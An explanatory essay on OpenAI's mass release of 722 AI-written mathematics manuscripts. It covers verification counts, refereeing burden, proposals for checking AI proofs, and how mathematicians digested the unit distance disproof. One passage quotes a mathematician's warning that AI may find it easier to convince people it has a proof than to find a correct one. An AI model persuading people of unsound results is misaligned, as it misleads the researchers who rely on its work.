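Few results attract as many volunteer checkers as the Riemann proof did. Six weeks before that proof, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts at once, more than half of them without a Lean proof. It did not submit them to journals, which would have looked for referees.

### What was in the October release

OpenAI's 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to an internal model it had not yet released. OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and added rules for revising and citing them.

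The manuscripts cover most broad areas of mathematics, including number theory, geometry, algebra and topology. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of problems in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. Those two fields make up about a fifth of the release.

The problems vary widely in importance. One group includes the Unique Games Conjecture. One paper shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Another shows that, in a game related to noughts and crosses, 21 moves are enough for a player to claim six squares that form a shape called Snaky.

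OpenAI often wrote several papers about one problem, so there are more papers than problems. The Unique Games group contains a proof of the conjecture and separate papers that prove some of its best-known consequences directly. These direct proofs rely on older, established theorems, so they could be correct even if the main proof is wrong.

### Why the counts differ

Several figures for the release are in circulation, and most of them count different things:

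| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 719 | manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | groups of related problems |
| about 4,000 | problems OpenAI gave to the model |
| 300 | main results with a Lean proof, according to OpenAI |
| 290 | theorems with some Lean code, according to Buzzard |
| 162 | manuscripts with Lean code, according to DeMillo and Lipton |

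Press reports of "nearly 400" or "more than 350" results are roundings of 372.

The figures for Lean are harder to reconcile. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure as 300 results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Leech and colleagues also give 42 per cent, but they list it among facts about the 372 problems, so a reader could easily take it to mean 156 problems. Buzzard's count of 290 is close to OpenAI's, but excluding the 38 or so whose code does not state the main theorem leaves about 250, or roughly 35 per cent of the manuscripts.

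DeMillo and Lipton's figure of 162 is much lower. They may have counted groups of papers, since OpenAI's repository documents the Lean code by group, with one page for all the papers on a problem. If so, 162 out of 372 is 44 per cent, close to OpenAI's percentage.

### What has held up

OpenAI warned in the repository that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". It withdrew three papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two depended on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

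Together these make 17 papers, or 2.4 per cent of the release. The share with mistakes is probably higher, because nobody can read more than a few such papers closely in four days. Mistakes can also spread, as the sign error did. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, relies on two new papers that nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

The result on the zeta function is much better verified. It came with a Lean proof whose statement is only nine lines long, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. In November the Riemann proof confirmed it in a different way. Nobody has to referee the 199-page October paper to know that its theorem is true, although its method may still be useful.

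Stronger theorems superseded at least two other October results. One paper had shown that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows no faster than about n^(9/4), and seven weeks later OpenAI settled the exact rate. Another had given a lower limit on how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. Valiant's conjecture, which now has a proof, implies a stronger limit. A referee who agreed to review either paper in October might still have been reading it when the stronger result came out.

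Nobody seems to have published a count of how many October results experts have confirmed, or how many were already in the literature. Some of the methods were certainly in the literature already. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised that the solutions to two very different problems used a technique from his paper with Sabine Braun. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

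### How mathematicians received the papers

Many of the first reactions were admiring. The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, who said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". In Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens said he had considered the zeta function result science fiction. Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field.

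People who tried to read the papers were less happy. In The Conversation's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He told her that the paper was unintelligible, and that if he had received it as a journal editor "it would have gone straight into the bin". That was only one paper, but Henry Wilton, writing in Proofs and Prompts, had the impression from a quick look that the quality of the writing varied wildly. OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

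In *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*, a report for American public radio two weeks after the release, Brumfiel (2026) wrote that AI proofs had left mathematicians with "a lot of extra homework". The Association for Human Mathematics had already condemned OpenAI, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson found the complaint absurd and imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities.

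The comparison with Ramanujan is a good answer to the idea that mathematicians should only consider theorems they asked for. It is less helpful on how to read and check hundreds of AI papers, because Hardy had only one Ramanujan to deal with and could work with him in person for years.

### How much work is it?

The 722 papers are not overwhelming by number alone, since mathematicians post several thousand new papers a month on arXiv, the main website for preprints. The release was roughly a week's supply. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, an essay published three days before the release, Idrissi (2026) writes that even five years ago his daily arXiv notification contained far more than one person could absorb.

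A paper on arXiv normally has an author who has checked it and can answer questions, and most mathematicians can safely ignore most papers. The October papers named no authors, and many dealt with problems that specialists had worked on for years.

Wilton cares a lot about at least 13 of the problems, and expects that checking and digesting their proofs will take months. If that means three months, each problem takes about a week. At that pace, one person would need about seven years for all 372, and would have to be an expert in every field.

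Ordinary refereeing would take longer. If Lean covers 300 of the 719 manuscripts, the other 419 would need 838 reports, with two referees each. At a week per report, that would occupy about 210 people for four weeks. A week is optimistic for the longest papers, since Lee notes that some technical papers take years to review.

Mathematics has far more than 210 people who might help, but very few of them can judge any particular paper, and those few may have a dozen to read. A specialist in hyperbolic groups cannot pass the extra papers to a colleague who works on fluid equations.

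The model is also much faster than its readers. An average result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a 40-hour week of checking is about 13 times as long. If the rules leave checking to volunteers, the volunteers will fall further behind as companies run the models more.

### Requiring a formal proof

If OpenAI had published only results with Lean proofs, the October release would have shrunk to about 300 results and excluded the three withdrawn papers. The great advantage of such a rule is that the company, which has the computers and the models, would do most of the checking before anyone else had to read anything.

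People would still have to compare each Lean statement with the original problem, and the rule would have to require the code to prove the paper's main theorem. If a proof depends on another new paper, someone has to formalise that paper too, or the Lean version will assume its conclusion.

A formal proof also doesn't make a result important or its write-up readable. Lee's colleague might still have wanted to bin a paper that had a flawless Lean proof. If journals required formal proofs from everyone, they would also burden authors in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. It would be more reasonable to demand them from companies that publish in bulk than from a doctoral student with one theorem.

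### Requiring an author who can explain the argument

Idrissi is happy for an AI system to suggest the key idea of a proof, but he will not put his name on an argument just because it sounds convincing. He follows the advice of Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who tells young colleagues to use the tools, understand what they produce and be able to explain it.

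arXiv has had part of such a rule since 2023. It does not accept an AI tool as an author, and it holds the people who sign a paper responsible for everything in it. In January 2026 it also tightened its rules for first-time authors, who can no longer qualify with an institutional email address alone and need a record on arXiv or an established author to vouch for them. That may keep out some careless AI papers, but it had no effect on the October release, which OpenAI hosted elsewhere.

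Following this rule takes time. Students at the California Institute of Technology ran into this problem when they planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that thousands of people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared it would produce a lot of "mathematical slop". The organisers and some of the critics then agreed on a new format. Teams would spend 40 hours looking for new proofs of old results, and some would spend the next two months revising and writing up what they had found, with help from mentors.

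At two months each, the 372 groups of problems would take one team 62 years, or 62 teams one year. The October problems are harder than most that students would choose, but professionals would also work faster. A company of OpenAI's size could afford something like this, but OpenAI has instead promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major AI results, which will help people understand the papers after publication.

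A proof can be wrong even if its author can explain it. Wiles could explain his argument in June 1993, but it had a gap. A strict rule requiring an explanation would also have kept the Riemann proof unpublished, because nobody could yet explain it, even though Lean had checked it.

### Asking other AI models

When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time. He does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

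Suppose each of three models misses the mistake in 100 out of 1,000 faulty proofs. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it in only about one proof. But if 50 of the proofs contain a kind of mistake that none of these models notices, perhaps because they learned from similar texts, then at least those 50 get past all three, and a fourth model of the same kind would not catch them.

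Models can also reject good work. Lee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about some of the October papers, and it dismissed at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That response does not establish whether the paper was wrong. Sensational claims about famous problems have usually been false, and a model that has learned this pattern may reject a correct proof because of its title.

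A specific objection from an AI reviewer is much more useful than an overall verdict. If a model flags a sign that changes between two lines, a mathematician can look at those lines and decide within minutes whether it is a mistake. A report that the whole paper seems fine gives the mathematician nothing specific to check. AI reviewers are therefore useful for finding mistakes in the prose-only papers, and cheap enough to run on all 419, but their approval should not count as a referee's.

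Idrissi also wants people to keep auditing AI arguments to provide evidence of how reliable the systems are. Sampling would make this manageable. If experts thoroughly checked 40 of the 419 papers, chosen at random, and found no serious errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 30 of the 419 were faulty. Someone who wanted to build on a particular theorem would still have to read its proof.

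### Publishing results as data

The October repository already resembles a database more than a journal. It has a numbered catalogue and a public history file of corrections. OpenAI could withdraw three papers within a day, whereas a journal may need months to retract one.

For each result, a better version would record whether it has a formal proof, who has compared the formal statement with the original, and which other results it depends on. If someone then found a sign error in one paper, every result that relies on that paper would automatically get a warning. Mathematicians could look up whether a conjecture was settled instead of reading a manuscript to find out, and nobody would have to present all 722 documents as ready for a journal.

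Someone would have to maintain such a database, and it should probably not be the company whose results it contains. OpenAI says it is exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. A larger problem is that a list of true statements leaves out the ideas used to prove them. Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the October papers, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. They need readable proofs for that, and Idrissi points out that somebody has to be given the time and recognition to write them.

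## What is a proof worth if nobody understands it?

Mathematicians could learn from a database entry that a conjecture is true without learning why. How much they would lose depends on what they want from a proof, and they disagreed about that long before AI systems proved anything. In his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American geometer William Thurston wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding," and he rejected the usual idea that they make progress by proving theorems.

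Thurston thought computers had made it easier to see that people want to understand a proof as well as know that the result is true. Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four colour theorem caused a lot of controversy. He thought this came from a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared people who felt this way to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list, because they wanted to understand something about primes.

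Understanding in this sense is more than following each step. Thurston listed seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and what a graph looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. All seven give the same answers, but a student who knows only the rules for calculating often does not notice when a derivative would help.

Thurston had also seen the effects of proving theorems faster than other people could understand them. As a young man he proved a series of major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers roughly as pages divide a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought good problems remained, but his papers assumed a background that few readers had, and he had left other people little credit to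 earn. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people and tried to convey how he thought.

An AI system that solved a field's main problems but explained them badly would repeat Thurston's mistake on a larger scale. But the story of foliations is Thurston's account of one field, and he had a stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example, because he never published one of his most important proofs in full. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn called his essay extremely thoughtful but complained that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Lean now offers a more reliable record than they could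 have hoped for, but it doesn't supply the understanding that Thurston wanted.

### Theorems as a stand-in for understanding

Mathematicians get jobs and prizes mostly for theorems, which is odd if understanding is the product. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes the profession's unwritten rules in his essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026): definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

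His best example is his own career. In an old preprint he introduced a more general framework for Garside theory, a small branch of algebra. The hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. After that he knew the theorem was true, and the proof took a few pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to solve a classical problem, which permanently raised his standing. He calls the David who solved the problem "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

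Committees used to be able to reward understanding reasonably well by counting theorems, because a person who proved a hard theorem had nearly always understood something new. Once a model can prove the theorem, a proof no longer shows that anyone has. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, concludes optimistically that people are mourning the wrong loss, since theorems were "always the residue of the work, not its product".

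Proving theorems also tests whether people understand as much as they believe, as Wiles found when a referee questioned a step in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians who no longer proved anything hard would need another reliable way to find out when they are confused.

### What should people do with AI proofs?

David Manderscheid expects mathematicians to move from solving problems to digesting AI proofs. His forecast assumes that AI systems will keep producing correct proofs faster than people can absorb them, that these proofs will be of limited use until someone explains them, and that people will do the explaining. The October release supports the first two assumptions, but the third is less certain.

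Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to interpret and combine what AI systems produce, repair and formalise the existing literature, and invent new forms of exposition. In *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI*, Mark Kisin of Harvard compares the future mathematics department to an English department, whose staff mostly analyse literature rather than write it. Mathematicians would study AI proofs closely and teach them in seminars.

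Ngô Bảo Châu, a Fields medalist, thinks that people should study AI output as they study nature. Biologists assume that a cell has a structure they can discover by observation and experiment, even though it comes with no explanation. A proof that no person wrote may have such a structure too. Lean makes the experiments unusually clean, because someone can delete an intermediate result and see whether the rest still compiles, or weaken an assumption and see which step fails.

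Cutts also expects mathematics after AI to look more like a natural science. She estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years just to read the 17 million lines of the original Riemann proof, so anyone who studies it has to be selective, as a biologist is. She contrasts this with the view of Jordan Ellenberg. A year before Alpöge's announcement, he said of a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists," and said he would not regard it as a proof.

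The comparison with nature has a weakness, because the laws that physicists discover hold everywhere, whereas an AI proof is only one of many possible routes to a theorem. Some of its features may reveal something about mathematics, while others may only reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote it, and an observer would have to tell them apart.

William Benzon calls the results a gift that takes work to unwrap. He also compares chess and language as objects of computation. Chess has 64 squares, fixed rules and a definite result, so a program can measure its own improvement, but no rule determines whether a reader has understood a sentence. Mathematics involves both kinds of task. A proof in Lean resembles a game of chess because the kernel can check whether it is valid, while an explanation succeeds only if somebody understands it. This may help to explain why AI systems have become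 good at finding proofs before becoming good at writing them up. Developers can train a model on millions of results from a proof checker, but nothing comparable exists for clarity.

In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Tao remarked on the underlying problem of having answers without understanding. Manderscheid's digesters would address it by rewriting each proof for other people. Ngô's observers might look for patterns across hundreds of proofs without following any one to the end.

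### How people digested the unit distance proof

The best-documented case of mathematicians digesting an AI proof began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's belief about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

His own best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points that are *a* steps apart horizontally and *b* steps apart vertically are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart, so he looked for a distance that occurs in many directions. Since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5. At distance √1,105, it has 32. Shrinking the grid then makes that distance 1.

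The number 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17. Multiplying by another prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, such as 29, doubles the number of directions again, but it also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to grow. Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the extra part above a fixed positive amount, but the model found one that does.

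Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI verified the argument, and the company then asked outside specialists to check it. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the relevant number theory and quickly convinced himself that the argument was correct. Litt and eight other mathematicians then wrote a version for human readers, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

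Grid points can be written as numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly 1 away from zero. Factorisations can therefore be used to produce unit distances.

Number theorists know of larger systems in which one ordinary prime splits into many such pairs of factors. Three pairs with ten ways to use each give 1,000 combinations. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes. With 20 classes, at least one contains 50 or more combinations, and comparing these yields 50 different numbers of size 1. Alon and colleagues isolated this counting argument in one short lemma. A second lemma turns the numbers into points on the plane. A large number system forms a grid in a space of many dimensions, and Scientific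 American calls the points its flattened "shadow".

Larger systems also produce more points, which could cancel out the gain. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides an endless series of ever larger systems in which this doesn't happen. Alon and colleagues traced this and other ingredients to earlier work, some of it on quite different questions. The use of number systems of growing size for a problem in the plane was new.

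With hindsight, Alon and colleagues found the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". It built its systems in steps of three and used many primes. Victor Wang suggested steps of two, and Will Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough; the published example uses 101. Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model used threes, although its reasoning record includes a remark about possible "nuisances" with twos. The choice had little to do with why the theorem is true, so someone who studied the original proof as a natural object could have spent a long time explaining a quirk of the model.

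People missed the counterexample partly because few had looked for one to a conjecture they believed, but Sawin identified a subtler reason. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one larger number system and use more and more primes. Whichever system one picks, this gives exactly the bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. The model instead fixed the primes and let the system grow. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of doing this when he once tried to build a counterexample, but found the idea too daunting to pursue.

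The simplified proof gives n^(1 + δ) unit distances with δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. If we ignore constant factors, n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014, so that n^δ reaches 2 with about 2 × 10²¹ points. His paper is about as long as OpenAI's original.

Others then improved his choices of primes, often with ChatGPT's help. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) turned the search for good choices into an optimisation problem for a computer. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of the bounds, shows several records set within a week. It also lists a result by Sawin that the method cannot raise δ above roughly 0.243.

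**Making it simpler.** Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof using elementary tools. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, describes a formalised version. The result is weaker than OpenAI's theorem but still refutes the conjecture in its original form.

| Version | Unit distances among n points | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | n^(1 + c/log log n) | a square grid |
| OpenAI's model | n^(1 + δ), value of δ not given | number systems of growing size |
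| Alon and colleagues | δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁸ | one prime in place of many |
| Sawin | δ ≈ 0.014 | every step sharpened |
| Best in the table by about 25 May | δ ≈ 0.036 | further refinements by people and ChatGPT |
| Alpöge | more than n^(1 + C/log log n) for any constant C | elementary tools, one page |

**Using the idea elsewhere.** On 28 May, eight days after the announcement, Schildkraut (2026) presented a disproof of another Erdős conjecture in a talk at Stanford. This conjecture concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers in a set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums and 9 different products, counting a number paired with itself, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős conjectured that in a large set at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size. Schildkraut, Bloom, Sawin and Dmitrii Zhelezov showed that the conjecture is false for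 the real numbers, again using number systems of growing size.

*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) explains where both constructions come from and why they work. Sawin examined two closely related problems and found serious obstacles to using the method there, which could save others months of work.

In July, Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) looked for a route to the result that used as little number theory as possible. AI tools had helped explain the constructions to him. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), from the same month, began as a plan to use similar number systems, a method its author had learned from an AI proof, to improve an exponent in another geometric problem from about 0.811 to 0.8. Another model, GPT-5.6 Pro, supplied a further idea that brought the exponent down to 2/3, the best possible value.

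Bloom asks whether any AI proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer for this one is "a moderated yes". He thinks number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but that the proof brought no powerful new tools to geometry.

The unit distance proof was also unusually easy to understand. The final version is only a few pages long, and a graduate student who has taken a course or two in algebraic number theory could follow it. Wang thinks the participants might have been less willing to check the details if it had been even a little longer. Nine people of this calibre will not gather for every paper in a release as large as October's.

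### Could AI do the explaining as well?

The forecast that people will digest AI proofs could be wrong, because AI may become better at digesting them too. Gowers guesses that models will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. A system that can do all that could probably explain proofs as well. Rubinstein wrote his long guide to the Riemann proof with several AI models, and Moshkovitz needed AI help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

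A model could also write a separate explanation for every reader. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts would have needed an hour's lecture. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but would have taken topologists an hour. A human author usually has time for one version, which only some readers can follow.

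One reply is that an explanation is worth nothing until somebody understands it. Thurston held this view later in life, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a post in which he wrote that mathematics exists only "in a living community of mathematicians". This is a reason to keep understanding as a goal, but it gives little support to Manderscheid's forecast. Someone who learns a theorem from an excellent AI explanation is a student, and a department may not need many professionals to digest proofs if everyone can ask a model to explain them.

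A better reply is that Lean's kernel can check a proof, but no comparable program can check an explanation of why the theorem is true. A fluent explanation may leave out the step that matters. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine authors on the unit distance proof, warned that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The same is probably true of explanations. People can test an explanation by using it, as Schildkraut and his colleagues did when they applied the unit distance method to sums and products. Models may eventually run such tests too, but people will still have to use an explanation themselves to know whether they have understood it.

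People will also have to decide what deserves an explanation. In his July lecture, Tao predicted that a shortage of proofs could turn into an overload, and The Decoder reports that he saw a lasting role for mathematicians in judging which results matter and how to present them. A model can generate opinions about which results matter, but the answer depends partly on what people want to know.

Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician quoted in the same article, dismisses all this as self-reassurance. For him, creating new mathematics was a spiritual experience that judging or admiring a machine's proofs cannot replace. Even if he is right, digesting proofs can still be useful, though it may not be the work people entered mathematics to do.

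### Proofs with no short explanation

Some theorems may have no proof that a person could understand. The shortest proof of a statement can be extremely long compared with the statement itself. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then determine whether a given statement has a proof by checking every text up to that limit. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, so no such formula exists. Nobody knows how many of the theorems mathematicians care about need extremely long proofs.

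In his part of the unit distance paper, Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty that matters to people by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof. An expert without a hint could try every possibility, so a hint containing k yes-or-no answers saves at most 2ᵏ attempts, or about a thousand for ten answers and a trillion for 40. For the unit distance proof, the hints would include "look for a counterexample" and the advice to let the number system grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects the whole list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof about distinct distances, which used several surprising ideas, would need a much longer one.

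A long first proof is weak evidence that no short one exists. Anthropic soon shortened the Riemann proof drastically, and Sawin simplified the unit distance proof as soon as he read it. People and models rarely find the best proof first, and models are even less likely to when nothing pushes them to be brief.

The four colour theorem is a harder case, because after 50 years its proof still depends on a computer. Mathematicians know why checking a finite list of arrangements is enough, but they can't explain why every arrangement passes except by saying that the computer checked it. The Riemann proof may turn out to be similar, with people able to learn the plan but taking a large remainder on trust. For that remainder, Ngô's approach seems more promising than Manderscheid's, since an astronomer can work with a catalogue of stars without knowing why each star is where it is.

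A proof can be long without being obscure. Wiles's proof is long and draws on a lot of theory, but its parts are meaningful on their own and people use them for other purposes. Litt suspects that many more famous problems have fairly short, clever solutions, but notes that answers in his own area have usually required new theory. If AI systems start to build such theories, whether people can learn the concepts will matter more than how long the proofs are.

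### Useful without being understood

A theorem can be valuable to people who have no idea why it is true. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is a practical example. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime, and Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis holds, running the test with every whole number up to 2(ln n)² guarantees a correct answer. For a 300-digit number that means fewer than a million runs, each of which a computer finishes very quickly. The hypothesis was unproved until November, but the guarantee now holds outright, and a programmer who relies on it needs to know only that Lean accepted the proof.

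Thurston wrote that theorems are "wasted if nobody else learns them", but Miller's test shows that this is too strong. For the same reason, it is hard to share Ellenberg's indifference to a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis. Such a proof would also establish the many theorems that assume the hypothesis, even if nobody ever read it.

But few open problems have so many results that depend on the answer, and the unit distance conjecture had hardly any. If OpenAI had published only a certificate that the conjecture was false, geometers would have stopped trying to prove it and might have started looking for counterexamples. That would have been useful, because Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. But the people who disproved the sum-product conjecture had seen how the construction worked.

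An opaque proof is valuable when it establishes a statement that others have long assumed, but much less so when it solves a problem that people worked on mainly because they expected to learn something from the solution. Bloom says a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, and he suspects that some people in the field are a little disappointed with what they got instead.

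### How fast can people understand?

The writer dynomight reports being about 50 per cent more productive with AI. That gain is substantial but small compared with the speed of the models, which can produce in an hour what once took weeks. The gap may exist because the person still has to understand the work.

Suppose AI makes its user 50 per cent more productive, so that a project that used to take 30 days now takes 20. If the model's share of the work took no time, the person would spend all 20 days on things only they can do, such as reading, checking and working out what the result means, and a faster model would save no more time. Someone content not to understand the result could skip most of those days, which is why a company can publish papers much faster than specialists can understand them.

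These numbers are illustrative, and one person's estimate of their own productivity is weak evidence about mathematicians in general. But the arithmetic applies to anyone who insists on understanding. If understanding takes half of a project, even an infinitely fast prover can only double the person's speed, and if it takes a fifth, the limit is five times. In the 30-day project, an AI system whose explanations halved the remaining 20 days would make its user three times as fast as before AI. Better explanations would help that person more than any further improvement in finding proofs.

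## Could AI bring mathematics as a field to an end?

Some mathematicians fear that soon hardly anyone will have a job that involves learning from mathematical explanations, and even a perfect explanation is useless unless somebody wants to learn from it. Neil Saunders, in Mapping Ignorance, sees a threat to the whole field. He points to the year's results, from the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis, and to how quickly they came.

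Saunders's starkest testimony comes from Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies random systems, such as a liquid seeping through porous rock, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris. On 12 October, six days after OpenAI's mass release, a headline in the French newspaper Le Monde quoted him as saying that the company had annihilated his field. Saunders adds that Duminil-Copin thought the release could "dismantle" mathematics as a discipline. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026) reports that he worried about research careers and about young people no longer wanting to start one. The field lost open questions on which specialists had expected to spend years, but its theorems are as true and useful as they were before the release.

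### What would it mean for mathematics to end?

The results that Saunders lists show that AI can answer many of the questions mathematicians had written down. Whether this threatens the whole field depends on what the field is for. The mathematician Sarah Hart observes in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026) that if it is for proving theorems, the week of the October release was bad for human mathematicians. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) asks whether mathematicians are trying to discover new truths, to help people understand the old ones, or to train students to think. He suspects that the worries don't quite match reality, partly because mathematicians have never agreed on the answer.

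People who warn of the end of mathematics may mean that fewer people will have research jobs, that people will understand less mathematics, or that the stock of known results will stop growing. These need not happen together. The job of "computer", a person who did calculations by hand, disappeared while the amount of calculation in the world grew enormously. Thurston's early theorems drove other researchers away from foliations, but everything he had proved was still known. Mathematicians could also remain fully employed and publish more than ever while understanding less and less of what they publish.

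### A scenario in which progress stalls

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described such a future in August, at a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI. Sebastian Bubeck had asked him to talk about the future everyone would like to avoid. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) assumes that AI becomes reliably superhuman at mathematics, and tells a story in which mathematical progress stalls anyway. Litt says explicitly that the story is not a prediction.

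The story starts from trends he could already see in 2026. Mathematicians were posting far more combinatorics papers each week than a few years earlier, and nobody knew how many of the extra ones were correct or whether anyone read them. On the question-and-answer site MathOverflow they were posting fewer questions and also fewer answers. Different groups kept solving the same problems. Three of them found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, and two said that AI had found theirs. (The conjecture concerns a sum of independent random quantities that are never negative and have an average of at most 1 each. It says that the sum has at least a 1/e chance, about 37 per cent, of ending up less than 1 above its own average.)

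These trends do harm only if papers multiply faster than people can engage with them. MathOverflow's figures are weak evidence that this is happening. Litt acknowledges that the site was already declining because people had moved to chat services such as Discord. A mathematician who gets a good answer from a chatbot also has no reason to post the question, and may have learned just as much.

The problem in 2027 is what universities reward. If they keep hiring people for theorems and solved conjectures, Litt thinks the best career strategy will be "playing the slot machine for conjectures". A researcher can tell a coding agent to pick some conjectures, try to settle them and check the work. Some people already produce several short papers a day this way. Hardly anyone reads them, sometimes not even the author, and nobody becomes an expert by producing them.

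Using AI to attempt mathematical problems is already cheap. djbinder estimates that a successful solution cost about $110 in computing on average, based on the nine ordinary problems with usable data. Navier–Stokes, which djbinder treats as an outlier, cost about $2.7 million. If failures cost as much as successes and one attempt in eleven succeeds, as in the October release, each solution costs about $1,200 including failed attempts. By comparison, djbinder estimates that a typical paper takes a person four to five months of full-time research.

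This stage will happen only if universities, journals and prize committees keep rewarding the wrong thing, so it is the easiest one for mathematicians to prevent. Some have started to try. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) panel on 16 November, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that the profession needs other ways to assess understanding, according to WebWire's *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*. In early December, three theoretical computer scientists were surveying their colleagues on how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should change. But a survey is far from a new hiring rule, and models have been improving much faster than universities change.

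Secrecy makes matters worse. Models can almost reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas, and some AI results finish problems on which people had recently done the deep work. Anyone who talks about an unfinished project therefore risks losing it to someone with a model. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss theirs. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, doubts that mathematicians were ever that open. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that he has always thought twice before discussing his ongoing projects. If he is right, AI has made an old habit worse, but these anecdotes can't show by how much.

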